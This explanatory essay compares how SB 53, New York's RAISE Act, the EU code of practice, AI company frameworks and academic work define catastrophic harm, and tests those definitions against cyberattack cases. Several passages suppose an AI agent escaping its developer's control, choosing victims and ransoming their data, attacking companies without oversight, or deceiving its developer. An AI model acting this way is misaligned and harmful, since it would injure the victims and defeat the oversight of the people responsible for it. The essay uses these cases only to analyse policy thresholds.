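The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. Under California's AI law, a risk can be catastrophic if it involves more than $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm", its term for the worst outcomes, is hundreds of billions of dollars, at least eighty times the Jaguar Land Rover loss. Academic definitions require even greater losses, and the strictest requires that humanity never recover, with no dollar threshold.

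The definitions differ partly because people use them for different purposes. California uses its figure to determine which risks an AI company must plan for, while OpenAI uses its own to help decide which models need stronger safeguards. Academics mostly want to separate threats to the whole world from ordinary disasters.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion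 in "damage to, or loss of, property".

A large enough loss qualifies only if the model also gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that chose its own victims and held their data to ransom would meet this condition. A gang that directed a model step by step through attacks on a thousand factories probably would not, however much damage it did. The espionage campaign of 2025 is harder to classify because AI did 80 to 90% of the work but people still made a few of the decisions.

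The definition also covers only frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it excludes an attack with a smaller model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change that threshold.

SB 53 does not mention lost production. Spoiled meat and broken compressors are clearly damaged property, and a wiped customer database probably is too, because the law includes intangible property. A car that a factory never built is harder to count as damaged property. The law excludes falls in the value of shares, and a lawyer might argue that this exclusion would be unnecessary unless other financial losses counted. But shares are intangible property, so the exclusion makes sense even if lost income never counts. Insurers also distinguish property damage from lost income. The US government exercise quoted by Carpenter and colleagues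 lists property damage and business interruption as separate losses.

The bill's history also supports the narrower reading. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the limits as 100 people and $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". The final version lowered the first limit to 50 people and dropped the reference to money. Under the narrower reading, a cyberattack could stop factories for months and bankrupt their suppliers without reaching the $1 billion limit.

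The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has an almost identical definition, which also excludes losses in share value. Developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

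Both states require developers to report some events that are far smaller than a catastrophe. If a company loses control of a frontier model and one person is hurt, it must tell the authorities. But if an escaped agent stopped a food factory for a month, cost the owner $500 million and injured nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. California could therefore miss this kind of evidence, even though *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The report recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

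### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market, public health, safety or society as a whole, and can spread widely. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the act. The code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a systemic risk. Each company sets its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable.

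This definition is broader than California's in several ways. It has no single-incident rule, and lost production could count because a significant effect on the market is enough. It also covers models that help human attackers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the code, includes the risk that a model makes it much easier for people to carry out large cyberattacks.

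The European threshold for reporting incidents that have already happened is much lower. One death or serious harm to property can be enough. Companies have only two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could make it unclear whether even a week-long blackout counts, since engineers eventually restore the power.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

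OpenAI uses two sets of figures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* follows California's law in setting the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of "property damages or losses" from a single incident. That wording is slightly looser than the law's and might cover lost production. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Lost production clearly counts as economic damage, and the harm does not have to come from a single incident.

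OpenAI set the higher bar so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention. The company assesses what a model could do before any harm occurs. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework, so its figures may change.

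Anthropic's first policy on catastrophic risk, published in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. It covered harm that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework. The policy's change history (Anthropic, 2026), which runs to version 3.3 of May 2026, lists thresholds for what a model can do, such as help produce new biological weapons or speed up AI research, but gives no figure for deaths or dollars. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the company's regular assessments of its models, considers reversible and irreversible threats separately.

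Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capabilities. Its September 2025 version sets a level for models that help cyberattackers enough to cause additional severe harm, but it doesn't specify how much harm counts as severe. The level covers attacks that people direct. Regardless of their own policies, both companies must plan for harm on the scale defined in California law if they train models above the state's computing threshold and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

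### Worldwide harm and permanent outcomes

In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave the best-known academic definition of a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They admitted that this was vague and offered examples. A disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage would be too small, while one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses would count, even if some regions escaped. These examples differ by a factor of 1,000, and the definition doesn't settle whether losses in between would count. It covers disasters of any cause, whether or not they involve AI.

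Sienicki and Sienicki set the bar higher. Their October 2026 analysis considers how AI could contribute to three permanent outcomes:

- extinction, in which every human being has died
- irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation
- permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's future, with no realistic way to regain it.

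A severe disruption falls short of all three if people can recover from it. Suppose industry fails worldwide and half the harvest is lost. The survivors would live in many places with different climates, supplies and skills, and some could adapt. The disaster would not be existential in this sense if enough people survived, kept or rebuilt enough of what civilisation needs, and still controlled their future. This would be true even if hundreds of millions had died and the rebuilt society did not resemble today's.

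Anyone who argues that stopped farms and factories could end humanity's future therefore has to explain why recovery would fail as well as how the disaster would happen. In simplified form:

chance of a permanent outcome = chance of the disaster × chance that recovery then fails

If the disaster had a 1% chance of happening and recovery then had a 5% chance of failing (both figures are invented), the chance of both would be 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. An attack that disabled a country's engineers, communications and spare-parts factories would make both harder. A permanent outcome could also occur during the disaster, before any recovery began.

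Humanity could be disempowered without a disaster if companies and governments handed one decision after another to AI systems until nobody could take them back. A world in which AI systems ran every farm and factory smoothly might be closer to disempowerment than one that had just been through a month of blackouts.

This standard is useful for testing claims about human extinction but hard to apply to almost anything else. In the first year of a famine, for example, nobody could know whether the collapse was permanent. The standard would also be a bad guide to which disasters are worth preventing, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not offer it as one. They argue that evidence of severe disruption supports a weaker claim than evidence of extinction.

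### Five cases against the thresholds

The table compares the size of each loss with the definitions and lists AI's part in the loss separately. It leaves out Anthropic and Google DeepMind because neither has a current harm figure. The EU entries are rough judgements because the EU has no such figure either.

| Threshold | Refrigeration attacks (€20–90 million in France) | Jaguar Land Rover (£1.9 billion) | NotPetya (about $10 billion) | US grid attack ($100 billion) | Worldwide loss of industry (yields down 35–48%) |
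|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: over 50 people or $1 billion of property | No | Only if lost production counts | Probably | Almost certainly | Yes |
| EU: significant effect on the market or society | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably | Possibly, through trade | Yes |
| OpenAI's severe harm: thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | No | No | Not on cost, perhaps on deaths and injuries | Yes |
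| Serious damage to well-being worldwide | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Permanent outcome | No | No | No | No | Only if recovery fails |
| AI's part | None confirmed | None reported | None | Assumed | None in the model |

Whether a cyberattack qualifies can depend heavily on what counts as property, as the Jaguar Land Rover case shows. The company recorded £260 million (about $350 million) of cyber-related costs over two quarters. Even if all of that were property damage, it would be well below the $1 billion threshold, and most of the rest of the £1.9 billion loss was lost production. NotPetya is more likely to qualify because it destroyed data on a huge scale. If the White House estimate of $10 billion is right, property damage would have to make up only a little over a tenth of the loss.

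GovAI's example of a catastrophic cyberattack, a $100 billion attack on the grid, falls short of OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars. A similar blackout scenario from Lloyd's and Cambridge costs $130 billion in direct losses, or $544 billion with its wider effects. That blackout could therefore fall below or meet OpenAI's threshold, depending on which losses the company counts.

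No real case in the table meets California's full definition, because none has a confirmed role for AI. The imagined grid attack would qualify if AI agents carried it out without meaningful human oversight, but probably not if a state's hackers supervised them throughout, even though the same hospitals would lose power. This distinction is reasonable in a law about what AI developers must do, but it makes the definition a poor guide for a government deciding which blackouts to prepare for.

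### Harm that the definitions can miss

A rule that counts only the losses from a single incident can exclude a campaign of small attacks. Suppose an AI agent attacks 5,000 food companies over a year and does $400,000 of damage to each. The total is $2 billion, but if each attack is a separate incident, each falls far below the $1 billion threshold. Neither California's law nor New York's defines "incident", so a regulator might treat the whole campaign as a single incident.

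Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have long faced this problem. Their contracts often treat all the losses from one storm within a set period, commonly 72 hours, as a single event. A similar rule would make the October refrigeration attack in France one incident and the November wave another. It would still miss an agent that attacked a few companies every day for a year.

Hunger abroad is harder to count because it can reach people whose own farms and shops are working. Suppose a cyberattack halts a large country's grain exports and food prices rise by 25% in places that import grain. A family there with $100 a month used to spend $60 on food. The same food now costs $75, leaving $25 instead of $40 for rent, medicine and everything else. Ten million such families would lose $150 million a month, or $900 million over six months, which is less than $1 billion and includes no damage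 to property. A much smaller rise in prices would cost richer families the same amount but cause far less suffering.

If people in those families fell ill or died, the 50-person limit could apply instead. But someone would have to link the illnesses or deaths to the attack, and a drought or war might also have raised prices that year.

Deaths can also come to light long after an attack. In June 2024 ransomware disrupted Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. Even with a modern hospital's detailed records, it took the King's College Hospital trust a year to confirm that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's unexpected death during the disruption.

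After a famine, researchers would more likely compare the number of deaths with the number they would normally expect. They might estimate 10,000 extra deaths without showing that the attack killed any particular person. SB 53 sets no time limit between an incident and the deaths it causes, so the famine deaths could count in principle, but a court might not accept a statistical estimate as proof.

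### Pricing a disaster before it happens

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to estimate catastrophic losses before there is any record of them. One team writes detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams repeat the process as they learn more. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which seems wise, since someone who has spent months on a scenario may overestimate its likelihood. They also recommend studying several kinds of risk in parallel and describing what might stop each disaster as well as what might cause it.

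The simplest version of the paper's model comes from insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The total loss up to time *t*, X(t), is the sum of the losses Z from each of the N disasters in that period. In an invented example, underwriters expect one AI-driven stoppage of food factories every 50 years, with an average loss of $20 billion, so the expected loss is $400 million a year.

The model also gives the chance that a disaster will pass a particular threshold. In one simple case in the paper, losses follow an exponential distribution, so small losses are common and very large ones are rare. If the average loss is $20 billion, 95% of these stoppages would cost more than $1 billion, 61% more than $10 billion, and only 0.7% more than $100 billion. Regulators who agree about the risk could therefore classify nearly all of these stoppages as catastrophic, or almost none, depending on the threshold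 they use. The exponential distribution may understate the chance of the largest losses, because in many kinds of disaster a few events cause most of the damage.

This approach could include harm that the legal definitions miss. For example, a scenario can include deaths that a grain shortage causes in other countries two years later. But underwriters know most about insured losses, and many of these would be uninsured. They would also be estimating the frequency of events that have never happened, and people could trust a precise figure more than they should. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this uncertainty. They point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared definitions and reporting systems that let researchers count the harm from drugs.

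### For and against a threshold in dollars

The best reason for a money threshold is that a cyberattack can do great damage without killing anyone. A rule based only on deaths would exclude both the Jaguar Land Rover attack and NotPetya. Developers and regulators can also check a dollar figure against company accounts and insurance claims, which is harder with a phrase such as "significant effect". Measuring harm in money also lets a government compare it with the cost of prevention. Carpenter and colleagues cite an economic model of AI regulation by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which the best policy depends on damage thresholds. They then ask how anyone would estimate the damage.

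Losses are hard to measure even after an attack. Economists could document only $1.8 billion of NotPetya's direct costs, less than a fifth of the White House estimate. California's 15-day deadline starts when an incident is discovered, but a developer may not know in that time whether the damage will pass $1 billion. Inflation also reduces the real value of a fixed threshold. If prices rose by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $740 million buys now, so the law would gradually cover smaller disasters.

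The ratio of money to people also varies widely between the definitions. California pairs 50 people with $1 billion, or $20 million a person. OpenAI's minimum for severe harm pairs 2,000 people with $200 billion, or $100 million a person. Bostrom and Ćirković's example of a large enough disaster pairs 10 million deaths with $10 trillion, or $1 million a person. Nobody intended these ratios as prices for a life, and the first two count serious injuries as well as deaths. But under OpenAI's rule, a purely economic disaster has to be unusually large, relative to the number of people harmed, to count as severe.

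GovAI suggests a threshold of $10 billion for judging AI capabilities, which is higher than California's figure and lower than OpenAI's. It would still undercount harm to poor people, who have little property to lose.

Measuring how many people are affected, and for how long, would avoid some of these problems. A 2018 EU regulation required cloud companies, search engines and online marketplaces to report outages of more than 5 million user-hours, such as one that cut off a million people for over five hours. A similar threshold for days without food, water or power would count poor and rich families equally, and inflation would not affect it. It would not count the stoppage at Jaguar Land Rover, where suppliers lost their income but no household went without essentials, so governments would still need a dollar figure as well.
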